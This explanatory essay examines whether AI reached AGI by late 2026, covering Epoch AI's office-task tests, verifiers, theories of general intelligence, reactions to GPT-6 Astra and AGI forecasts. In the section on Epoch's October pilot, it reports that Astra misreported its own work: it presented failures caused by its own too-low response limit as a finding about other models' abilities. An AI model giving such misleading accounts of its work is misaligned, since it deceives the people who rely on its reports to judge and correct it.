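In the same month, Epoch AI, a small research organisation, gave six leading models everyday tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. None met that standard on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

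An earlier round in October gives examples of these failures. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of the tested models' responses, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a mistake in its own set-up. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a simple one.

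A model can meet 82% of the requirements without passing a single task. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. With a 95% chance of meeting each one, it would still fail the task nearly two times out of three. Models may therefore be closer to passing than the lack of passes suggests, or they may be meeting the easy requirements and missing the hard ones. Hong and colleagues suspect that the scores partly reflect easier items.

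The choice of tasks also made it more likely that AI would fail all of them, because a test that drops each task once AI can do it is left with only tasks that AI cannot do. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

### Does the verifier make the difference?

A computer can check the proofs but not the office work. During training, developers can use such a verifier to reward every correct answer, which is how they have made models so strong in mathematics and programming. During use, a model can make many attempts and use the verifier to find a correct one, so it can succeed reliably even when most attempts fail. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts is right is 95%. If a model instead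 makes 300 attempts at designing a study, each with a 1% chance of being good, and cannot tell a good design from a bad one, it still has only a 1% chance of submitting a good one.

OpenAI's Unique Games paper comes close to a controlled comparison, because a verifier can check whether its proof is correct but not whether its writing is clear. Lean accepted the proof. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found the paper so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI help. She also found that its citations were often irrelevant.

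METR found a similar split in software, where agents succeeded substantially less often when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In a separate assessment, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

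Some of the contrast comes from how results are reported. A company can try a thousand open problems and announce only the ones it solves, whereas Epoch reported every task it set. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October results, since he assumed that OpenAI had tried it. If it had, the results left out at least one failure. A success rate on a list of open problems fixed in advance would be a fairer comparison with Epoch's test.

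Having a computer check the answers does not fully explain why models do better in some subjects than others. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Computers can check answers in both fields, so the difference presumably comes from what each company chose to train for.

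Clear goals may matter as much as checkable answers. Someone proving a theorem knows exactly what to prove, while someone designing a chart has to work out what readers need to notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to tell what the user wanted. Most of the evidence cannot separate the effect of clear goals from that of checkable answers, because tasks with checkable answers nearly always have clear goals too. METR's philosophical arguments are a partial exception, because the model knew it had to grade them and still fell short without an objective check.

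Epoch's employees have also learned over months what their colleagues object to and which reports readers found useful, which the models did not know. Missing background cannot fully explain the models' shortcomings, since Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of the house style and still produced a cluttered chart. But the employees' learning complicates the defence that office work lacks a verifier, because they have no program to grade their choice of research question either. They learn from slow and unreliable signals and remember the lessons, which a model with fixed weights can do only through notes or retraining.

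## Would meeting these criteria amount to crossing a threshold?

A threshold for AGI could be a natural change, like water freezing, or a line people choose, like the legal age of adulthood, which lawmakers set and sometimes change. If the threshold is natural, a system that gains the right abilities becomes a different kind of system, and researchers could discover when that happened. If it is chosen, people must first agree where to draw the line.

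### The case for a change in kind

The physicist David Deutsch holds that a system able to correct any error in its explanations can in principle create any explanation. On this view, a system is either general or it is not. An explanation accounts for what we see through things we do not see, and a good one is "hard to vary". The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons and also implies that Australia has summer in December, so nobody can alter the account without spoiling its predictions. A myth in which a goddess causes winter by mourning is easy to vary, because a different goddess would fit the facts just as well.

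*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) turns Deutsch's ideas into definitions. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system creates explanatory knowledge, so intelligence comes in degrees. It defines an AGI as a non-biological system "capable of the unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge", limited only by the laws of physics. A system either has this generality or lacks it, and any two systems that have it could in principle reach the same explanations, although one might take far longer.

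Thomas compares such systems to universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can all simulate one another if speed does not matter. Electronic circuits offer a simpler example of an all-or-nothing ability. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. In a circuit made only of these gates, switching an input from 0 to 1 can never switch the output from 1 to 0, so no such circuit can sound an alarm when a signal stops. Adding NOT gates, which swap 0 and 1, lets engineers build a circuit for every possible rule relating inputs to output. In Deutsch's argument, unlimited error correction has the same role as the NOT gate.

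Thomas argues that language models lack this ability because, like a pocket calculator, they have a fixed range of hypotheses. Training changes how much weight a model gives each hypothesis but not which hypotheses it can express, so some errors remain "unreachable". Suppose a system has only records of barometers falling before storms. The records are consistent with barometers causing storms, and also with low air pressure causing both. Pushing the needle down by hand would show which explanation is right, but a system that can only represent which events occur together cannot express the difference. Thomas also thinks much of chatbots' apparent insight comes from their users, who choose the questions, notice the failures and keep the good answers.

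The argument is weaker against a model that can write programs. A computer's processor is also fixed, but its software can express any computable theory. Models in the Schema harness, for example, wrote their theories of a game as programs and could rewrite them. Thomas would treat the harness as an engineer's addition, but once it is in place, the model proposes the new theories. Thomas also requires an AGI to create and change its own goals, which Schema does not test.

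### Limited time and memory

The weak point of Deutsch's argument is the step from "in principle" to "in practice". Exhaustive search, for example, can find any proof in principle. Thomas's definitions allow the reply that such a program is general within mathematics but almost completely unintelligent. This reply is consistent, but it makes generality worth very little on its own. Thomas could also reply that no verifier exists for explanations in general, so a system has to invent its criticisms as well as its theories.

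Circuits show how wide the gap can be between what is possible in principle and what is practical. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute every yes-or-no rule about 64 inputs, but for almost all of these rules even the smallest circuit needs more than 10^17 gates. Memory is a similar limit. A real computer can imitate every other computer only if someone keeps adding storage, and a person working through a long proof needs paper.

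A sharp threshold can still exist under such limits. Suppose that each repair to a program introduces k new errors on average. If k is below 1, the errors eventually die out, and clearing one original error takes 1 ÷ (1 − k) repairs in total, which is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If k is above 1, each round of repairs leaves more errors than the last. The threshold at 1 follows from the arithmetic, but the practical threshold depends on the time available. A system with time for only 20 repairs per original error needs a k of 0.95 or less.

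The threshold also varies by subject. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was good at revising its answers to logic problems but not to multiple-choice questions. Such a model would cross many small thresholds at different times. There would be a single threshold only if a system that can correct itself in one field could use that ability to learn to do so in the others. The little evidence on this is discouraging, since harnesses that models improved on some ARC-AGI-3 games did not reliably improve results on unfamiliar ones.

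### Profiles, vague borders and specialists

Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. treat intelligence as a profile of separate abilities, which need not improve together. AGI Society lists some of OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work with typed commands. The tests differ in difficulty, so these figures do not show which ability is strongest. They also are not evidence that Astra passed a single point at which everything became easy.

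When a test produces a profile of abilities, the threshold depends on how people combine the scores, and no experiment could show which rule for combining them is correct. A system that scores 95 on nine abilities and 20 on the tenth averages 87.5, so it qualifies if the average must reach 80 but fails if every ability must reach 50.

The term "AGI" may also be vague, like "bald." A man with no hair is bald and a man with 100,000 hairs is not, but no single hair makes the difference. Such terms are still useful because most cases are clear. A pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, and a machine that could do and learn everything people can clearly would be. Two people could agree on every fact about a system in between and still disagree about whether it is AGI. A vague boundary can still be crossed quickly. If AI systems go from clearly not AGI to clearly AGI in six months, the choice of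 an exact line changes the date of AGI's arrival by six months at most.

Some researchers think AI crossed the threshold years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language". He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already general because they could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can go on to master the rest. This is also a claim about a change in kind, but it does not require learning after release. In people, however, language is a separate faculty, and patients who lose it may still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such separation between language and reasoning.

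Yann LeCun objects to calling any mind "general", including the human mind. He and his co-authors argued, in proposing Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A rough calculation supports this. An 8-by-8 grid of black or white squares has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible patterns, so there are 2^(1.8 × 10^19) different rules for sorting the patterns into two groups. A brain with 100 trillion connections, each storing 30 bits, could represent at most 2^(3 × 10^15) of these rules. The first exponent is about 6,000 times the second, so the brain could not represent almost all of the rules.

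Deutsch's side can make the good reply that almost all of those rules are random lists, with no description much shorter than the list itself, so there is nothing in them to explain. Fewer than 2^1000 of them have a description shorter than 1,000 bits, and a brain can easily store any one of those descriptions. LeCun's point then becomes one about search, because a learner without helpful assumptions could not find even a 1,000-bit rule in any realistic time, and assumptions that help with some problems make others harder.

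### Has human-level intelligence already arrived?

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, all at the University of California San Diego, argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they define general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They therefore claim that AGI has arrived, but not that it crossed a natural threshold.

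Johnson, writing for the university, describes three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a Turing test that other researchers at the university reported in March 2025, judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real people as human. The second is expert work, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. The four researchers think current models meet the first two levels, which is more than we require of a person to consider them generally intelligent.

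One objection is that children learn a concept from a few examples, whereas language models need enormous amounts of data. The commentary answers that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. That is true of how well they play today, but if the rules of chess changed every five years, the fast learner would be a master again after one year and the slow learner would never catch up. The reply therefore holds only if the tasks stay the same, and in most jobs they keep changing.

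The philosopher Elisa Freschi objected in the comments at Daily Nous that a gap this large suggests different processes, with a baby recognising a pattern and a model relying on sheer quantity. Another commenter, David Duffy, doubted that the processes differ so much and compared models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, who in his view can still be generally intelligent.

The four researchers also regard speed and efficiency as possible results of general intelligence, not part of it. In the same discussion, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggested instead that if intelligence means behaving in ways that suit the circumstances, it presumably includes acting in time. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects more to the question than to the answer, and criticises the commentary for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same.

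Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, which scores on known tests cannot establish. They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

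Parts of this reply are now out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggled with long tasks and that their mathematical results mainly recombined known techniques. By November, models could complete tasks that take people a week, and OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. But in February, Quattrociocchi and colleagues had a strong case on learning. The leading models failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games that appeared the following month. This failure counts against the models under the *Nature* commentary's definition, which covers nearly everything people can do, because people can learn such games.

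### September 2026

The dispute became more heated when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI president Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left it to users to decide about Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

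In an interview before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it "hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". In his view, an AGI has to learn from its user and adapt, but whether it does this by changing its weights or by writing notes is a detail.

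Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote without qualification on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had made the chips for Astra's training and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. These ties give Huang a motive to exaggerate, but they do not make his claim false. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns.

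Huang had made such an announcement twice before, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that this was already possible, adding that Fridman "didn't say forever", according to Fortune (2026). Huang did not mention this standard in September. It is narrower than most, since building a company may not take the full range of human abilities.

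ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra beat the human baseline for action efficiency, but only in games with fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

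The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called Astra a genuine advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he was pleased that it built explicit models of the games, an approach he had urged for nearly a decade. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many failures on open-ended tasks. He was harsher about Huang's post, calling it an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

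Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, drew up in December 2024. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, making a Nobel-worthy discovery and turning any published proof into a form that a computer can check. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus knew of no AI that had managed any of them.

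A contributor called gleem in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* objects that the list is very hard to pass. Four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two require experts and four would challenge the most capable people alive. A candidate can miss only two of the ten, so it must succeed on at least two of the hardest four, and almost no human would pass. Success may therefore be good evidence of a system's ability, but failure is weak evidence of whether it matches a typical person.

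Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes a similar complaint but reaches the opposite verdict from Marcus. The consultancy published its own criteria in August 2025: learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. It judged that Astra only just met them, even though Astra's learning "dies with the run".

| Who | Standard | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
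| Brockman | Personal judgement | Perhaps AGI |
| Huang | None given in September | AGI |
| Forrester | Learning, collaboration and tool-building | AGI, barely |
| ARC Prize | Any human skill, learned as efficiently | Not shown to be AGI |
| Marcus | Eight of ten varied tasks | Not shown to be AGI |

These people largely agree about what Astra did. They differ over what the word requires, as one would expect if the border is vague.

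AGI Society compared Astra's results with a wider set of tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted test, and nobody had tried some of the proposed ones on Astra. For Turing's imitation game, it had to use results from earlier GPT models. It also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. A company whose systems can together do everything does not necessarily have one general system. For example, a stronger internal model had produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and Astra had only put the proof into checkable form and verified it.

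### The four readings tested

The amnesic patient H.M. is a counterexample to the claim that AGI must keep learning. The best reply is that he had already learned for decades, and that IQ tests miss the kind of loss that forced another patient to give up a PhD. Together, the two cases suggest that lasting learning is not needed to be intelligent at a given moment but may well be needed to do demanding work over months. So Forrester's remark that Astra's learning is lost when the run ends does not by itself rule out Astra as AGI, unless AGI has to be able to hold a job.

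Self-correction is more plausibly necessary than solving speed, because every existing system makes mistakes and small error rates add up. If each step of a task has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a system that cannot correct its errors has less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000 steps without one. Speed is necessary only up to a point. A system that needed a year to answer a simple question could not hold a conversation, but answering in a second instead of a minute would not make a system more general.

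A chess program with all three abilities would show that they are not sufficient for AGI. Requiring breadth as well, as ARC Prize's definition does, rules out the chess program. Oddly, though, a system that could learn anything would then count as AGI before it had learned anything. Thomas replies instead that the chess program can correct only errors it can express in terms of chess, so its error correction was never unlimited. If AGI requires unlimited error correction, no finite series of tests could prove that a system qualifies, and Thomas accepts that no test is definitive.

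The abilities may still be useful evidence, though a given test can quickly become weaker evidence. Suppose that in March an observer gave a new model a 10% chance of being AGI and believed that every AGI, but only one in 20 lesser systems, could master the ARC-AGI-3 games. A pass would have raised the probability to about 69%. By November, GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 had both mastered the games, but neither had met Epoch AI's standard for employees on a single task. If the observer concludes that half of all lesser systems would pass, the same result raises the probability to only 18%. Someone who thinks these models are AGI could fairly answer that many intelligent people would not meet Epoch's standard either.

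Results within single games give some support to the idea of a threshold. ARC Prize describes a "binary-like pattern", in which a model that understands the rules plays about as efficiently as a person, and one that does not makes no progress. It also calls Astra a "step-function change". But the best score on the games had already risen to 30.2% by July, before Astra's release. If the threshold were 80%, Astra would count as AGI with the adapter but not in the Standard harness. The abilities also arrived at different times. By the middle of the year, unaided revision usually helped, but clear gains from practice on a board game came only in the autumn. Models still do not learn lastingly by changing their own weights during use.

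Deutsch and Thomas could answer that performance is the wrong test, because a newly universal system may at first do no better than a specialised one. Researchers could check one implication of their view, that a system able to correct any error should not stay stuck forever on a problem that humans could explain. The average score on ByteDance's tasks followed a curve that levels off, but 12 hours is too short to tell whether the agents had reached a real limit or would have made further progress within a month.

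## How do these criteria change forecasts of AGI?

The choice of milestone can move a forecast of AGI by decades. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel chose learning as his milestone and gave 2032 as his 50/50 date for AI that learns on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work. An AI video editor, for example, would understand his tastes and his audience after six months as well as a human editor does.

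The Forecasting Research Institute instead used a performance milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a poll from April and May. Assuming that the milestone is reached this century, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) gave 2047. The dates would be later without that assumption. For example, an expert who sees an 80% chance of reaching the milestone this century, and a 50% chance of reaching it by 2050 if so, sees only a 40% chance overall of reaching it by 2050.

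Different people made the two forecasts, so part of the gap reflects disagreement about AI in general, but the word "every" also matters. Suppose AI has an even chance of mastering each of ten occupations by 2032. If the ten are independent, the chance that it masters all of them is 1 in 1,024. If a single ability would let AI master all ten, the chance is 1 in 2. Human-like learning on the job is the best candidate for such an ability, since a system that had it could learn each occupation as people do. Forecasters should put the two milestones close together if they believe this, and far apart if they think every occupation has its own obstacles.

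### Why train a skill that a model could learn?

By mid-2025, Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. He rated them 5 out of 10 at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, but the models made no lasting improvement. When Patel replaced a bad paragraph with his own version, a model's next suggestions were better, but only for that session.

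Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written advice. No student would learn to play this way, however much advice was passed on. He also found that summaries of long sessions left out important things. For example, Claude Code, a programming agent, would undo a hard-won improvement because the summary did not record the reason for it. He estimates that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

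In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also pointed to AI companies' spending on practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, as people do without rehearsing every program they might ever use, and that AGI is not near if they won't.

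Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel agrees, but argues that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist's next task is different too, so it would not be worthwhile to build a separate training process for each small part of a job.

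Patel considers two objections. One is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it. He accepts this for browsers and similar tools, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company. The other is that companies only need to train an excellent AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century.

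However, the companies' spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A company that expected models to learn on the job by 2030 would still train them to use spreadsheets in 2025 if it wanted customers in 2026. The spending shows that companies did not expect such learning within a year or two, which is consistent with Patel's date and with much earlier ones.

Patel gives a single date, but his reasoning implies that if AGI has not arrived by then, it may arrive much later. Developers have been increasing the computing power used for training more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years. Patel thinks this cannot continue past 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and money. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms, so he expects the chance of AGI in any given year to fall sharply.

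### Notes, tools and automated researchers

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that he was inclined to bet on AI learning on the job before 2032 and doing a small business's taxes from start to finish before 2028, the dates Patel had given. He argued that a model can take in far more advice than a saxophone student can, look up more when it needs to, and write its own tools. Its user can also restart it from the same point as often as they like. If a few corrected paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save such paragraphs and supply them at the start of every session. A programmer could likewise protect an improvement by explaining it in a code comment.

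Mowshowitz also thought the comparison with employees was unfair. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and several more years of supervised practice, and many other employees take years to produce more than they cost. Few companies had put comparable effort into teaching a model one job. This is a good reply to the claim that models cannot improve, but Patel is still partly right about cost, since someone has to do the teaching.

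Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, partly agreed with Patel. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, he predicted a superhuman AI programmer around early 2028, close to Patel's date for the taxes. But he gave even odds of human-like continual learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel. He expected AI programmers to speed up AI research so much that an advance that seems likely to come in 2032 would instead arrive within months.

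| Forecaster | Milestone | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Continual learning | End of 2028 |
| Patel, June 2025 | A small business's taxes | 2028 |
| Patel, June 2025 | Learning on the job like a person | 2032 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047, if this century |
| Experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if this century |

Patel and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the order of events. Patel thinks a system must learn like a person before it can replace researchers, while Kokotajlo thinks AI will first automate research and then discover how to learn that way. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comment Mowshowitz also quotes, saw no difference in kind between reinforcement learning and the way people learn at work. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own results and learned less from each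 experience, but were improving at both.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why the world might not be full of superintelligent machines in 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, answered that a model's weakest abilities hold it back. A model may write far more code than a person, but this does not make a researcher a hundred times as productive. His answer supports Patel's side of the dispute, at least for the models of September 2026.

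In his question to guests, Patel treats superintelligence by 2036 as the expected outcome, but the question is not a forecast. In December 2025, he estimated that human-level continual learning was another five to ten years away. That range, roughly 2030 to 2035, still includes his original date.

Patel's own office has since begun using an AI agent for some of this work. In an advertisement on the page for the September episode, he describes how Grok Bot, a sponsor's agent, opens an interview transcript, suggests edits using a file of his preferences, and sends him the clips it picks. Choosing clips is one of the tasks he had rated 5 out of 10, and the file resembles the saved examples that Mowshowitz recommended. However, an advertisement is weak evidence of the agent's quality, and Patel still employs human editors.

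### What copies could learn from one another

A model that learned on the job would have an advantage over any human employee, because its copies could combine their experience. Suppose an accounting fault turns up once in 10,000 working days. A human accountant works about 9,000 days in a 40-year career and may never see it. A thousand copies of a model would together see it about every ten days, and all of them could then know how to deal with it. Patel argued in June 2025 that a model that learned this way from every job in the economy might quickly become a superintelligence, even if nobody improved its algorithm.

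Beren Millidge, the technology chief of the AI company Zyphra, suggested to Patel how this might work. Specialised agents would do different jobs and send what they learned back to a central model, which would train on all of it in batches. The developers would have to prevent the new training from overwriting old skills, and separate lessons that apply everywhere from those that apply only in one office.

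This second problem creates a tension in Patel's position. He doubts that companies can train models for most jobs in advance because so much of the work is specific to one workplace. But the more specific the work is, the less copies of a model gain by pooling what they learn. For example, what a copy learns about one laboratory's slides is of little use in the next laboratory. Pooling would spread the general part of a job quickly, while each copy would still have to learn the local part for itself.

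Patel expects diminishing returns too. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. He suggests that the gains may follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in copies reduces errors by the same proportion. If that proportion were one half, a thousandfold increase in copies would cut errors to an eighth. Greenblatt adds that if learning efficiently from each experience takes a lot of computing, the change could be slower still.

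Patel also expects partial versions of continual learning to come first. He compares it to learning from text in the context. GPT-3 could do this in 2020, and developers were still improving it five years later. AI companies release new abilities early, so he predicted that at least one would offer something called continual learning in 2026, long before models matched people at it. He does not expect the first company to gain a lasting lead, because rivals would see roughly how it worked and soon copy it.

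Events in 2026 fit this picture better than they fit a sudden breakthrough. According to Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI’s biggest LLM launch of all time*, Astra came with an experimental feature for keeping notes and searching earlier parts of a long task. By November, Google and Anthropic both had models that improved with practice at a board game, though the models' weights stayed fixed and neither company had a clear lead.

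### How have the predictions done?

ARC Prize expected people to stay ahead of AI in action efficiency, but Astra overtook them about six months after ARC-AGI-3 launched. ARC Prize says its expectation still holds for systems that try moves by brute force, but the leading models no longer work that way.

Chollet had also expected slower progress. According to his own account, reproduced by a user in a Hacker News discussion, he was asked at the release when a leading model would master the test. He said about a year, depending on how directly companies aimed at it. Astra took six months, and Chollet said progress "happened about 2x faster than I anticipated".

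Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese report based on a story in The Decoder, adds that Chollet moved his AGI forecast to an earlier date, but it doesn't give the date. The words quoted above concern only the benchmark. If the remaining progress toward AGI also went twice as fast as expected, a forecast of ten years would shrink to five. But the fast result may have another explanation, since Chollet had warned in February that scores would rise quickly if the big companies targeted ARC-AGI-3 as they had its predecessor. To the extent that they did, the result is better evidence about the benchmark than about progress toward AGI.

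Astra's launch also shows how the choice of criterion affects a forecast. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games, even when both ran in the same harness. Its score of 169 on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, beat the previous best of 163 but was within the range expected from the existing trend. Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who judges progress towards AGI by how quickly models learn new games therefore had good reason to revise a forecast that day, while someone who follows broad performance had much less.

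In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast was bolder than most, but he still expected models to reach only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

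This is some reason to suspect that the Forecasting Research Institute's dates are too late, especially since its panel answered before the advances of the summer and autumn. But it is far from conclusive, because forecasts that people can score within 18 months tend to concern benchmarks and sales, and models can do very well on those without matching top professionals in every occupation. For example, the leading models failed at Epoch AI's office tasks in November.

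In December 2025, Patel wrote that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but useful only as fast as the pessimists predicted. Sales figures are evidence against the claim about usefulness. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Patel had expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. Models that don't retain what they learn on the job have therefore already brought in more revenue than his argument implied.

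### Moving the goalposts or learning where they were?

AI keeps meeting criteria that people once associated with AGI, and critics keep adding new ones. Patel admits that he has done this and defends it. He says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. Models have since gained general understanding, the ability to learn from a few examples, and reasoning, but by December 2025 they had not automated close to half. He concluded that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised.

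Patel's goal for AGI is the automation of 95% of knowledge work, and he treats learning on the job as one more thing that the goal turned out to require. Adding requirements is fair until the original goal has been met. For example, a town that wants safe drinking water can fairly add a test for lead if people still fall ill after the water passes a test for bacteria. Patel predicts that he will add further requirements by 2030. His dates allow for this, since he expects human-level continual learning in five to ten years but AGI in ten to twenty.

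Schulman described a cycle similar to Patel's. A new model appears, people call it AGI, and after about a month of use it starts to seem stupid. He could not say how many more times this would happen. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for judging chances from a short record, gives a crude estimate of the chance that the next ability will be the last one needed. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results. None of Patel's three abilities proved to be the last, so the chance is (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or one in five. This estimate ignores the possibility that each new criterion is closer to the goal than the one before.

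The argument against adding criteria is that someone who can always add another never has to admit being wrong. The user intenex, who was ready to call Astra AGI, asked the doubters what it would still have to achieve. Patel has an answer, but he measures automation partly by revenue, because he thinks companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for AI that could really replace their staff. Competition could make this measure unreliable by driving down prices. If AI did $100,000 worth of work for $1,000, only the $1,000 would count as revenue, so AI could automate most knowledge work without earning trillions.

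Forrester accuses independent critics of raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. Its example is Gary Marcus, who helped to develop the definition in *A Definition of AGI* and then, according to Forrester, shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. The dates do not support this account, because Marcus and Brundage had agreed on the tasks ten months before the paper appeared.

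People can also make the criteria for AGI easier to meet. Another user in the Hacker News discussion complained that companies had watered down the meaning of AGI, and quoted Sam Altman's description of it as equivalent to a median human you could hire as a remote co-worker. Altman has also set a higher bar, saying in a 2023 interview quoted in the same discussion that a very good AI that could not discover new physics would not complete OpenAI's mission.

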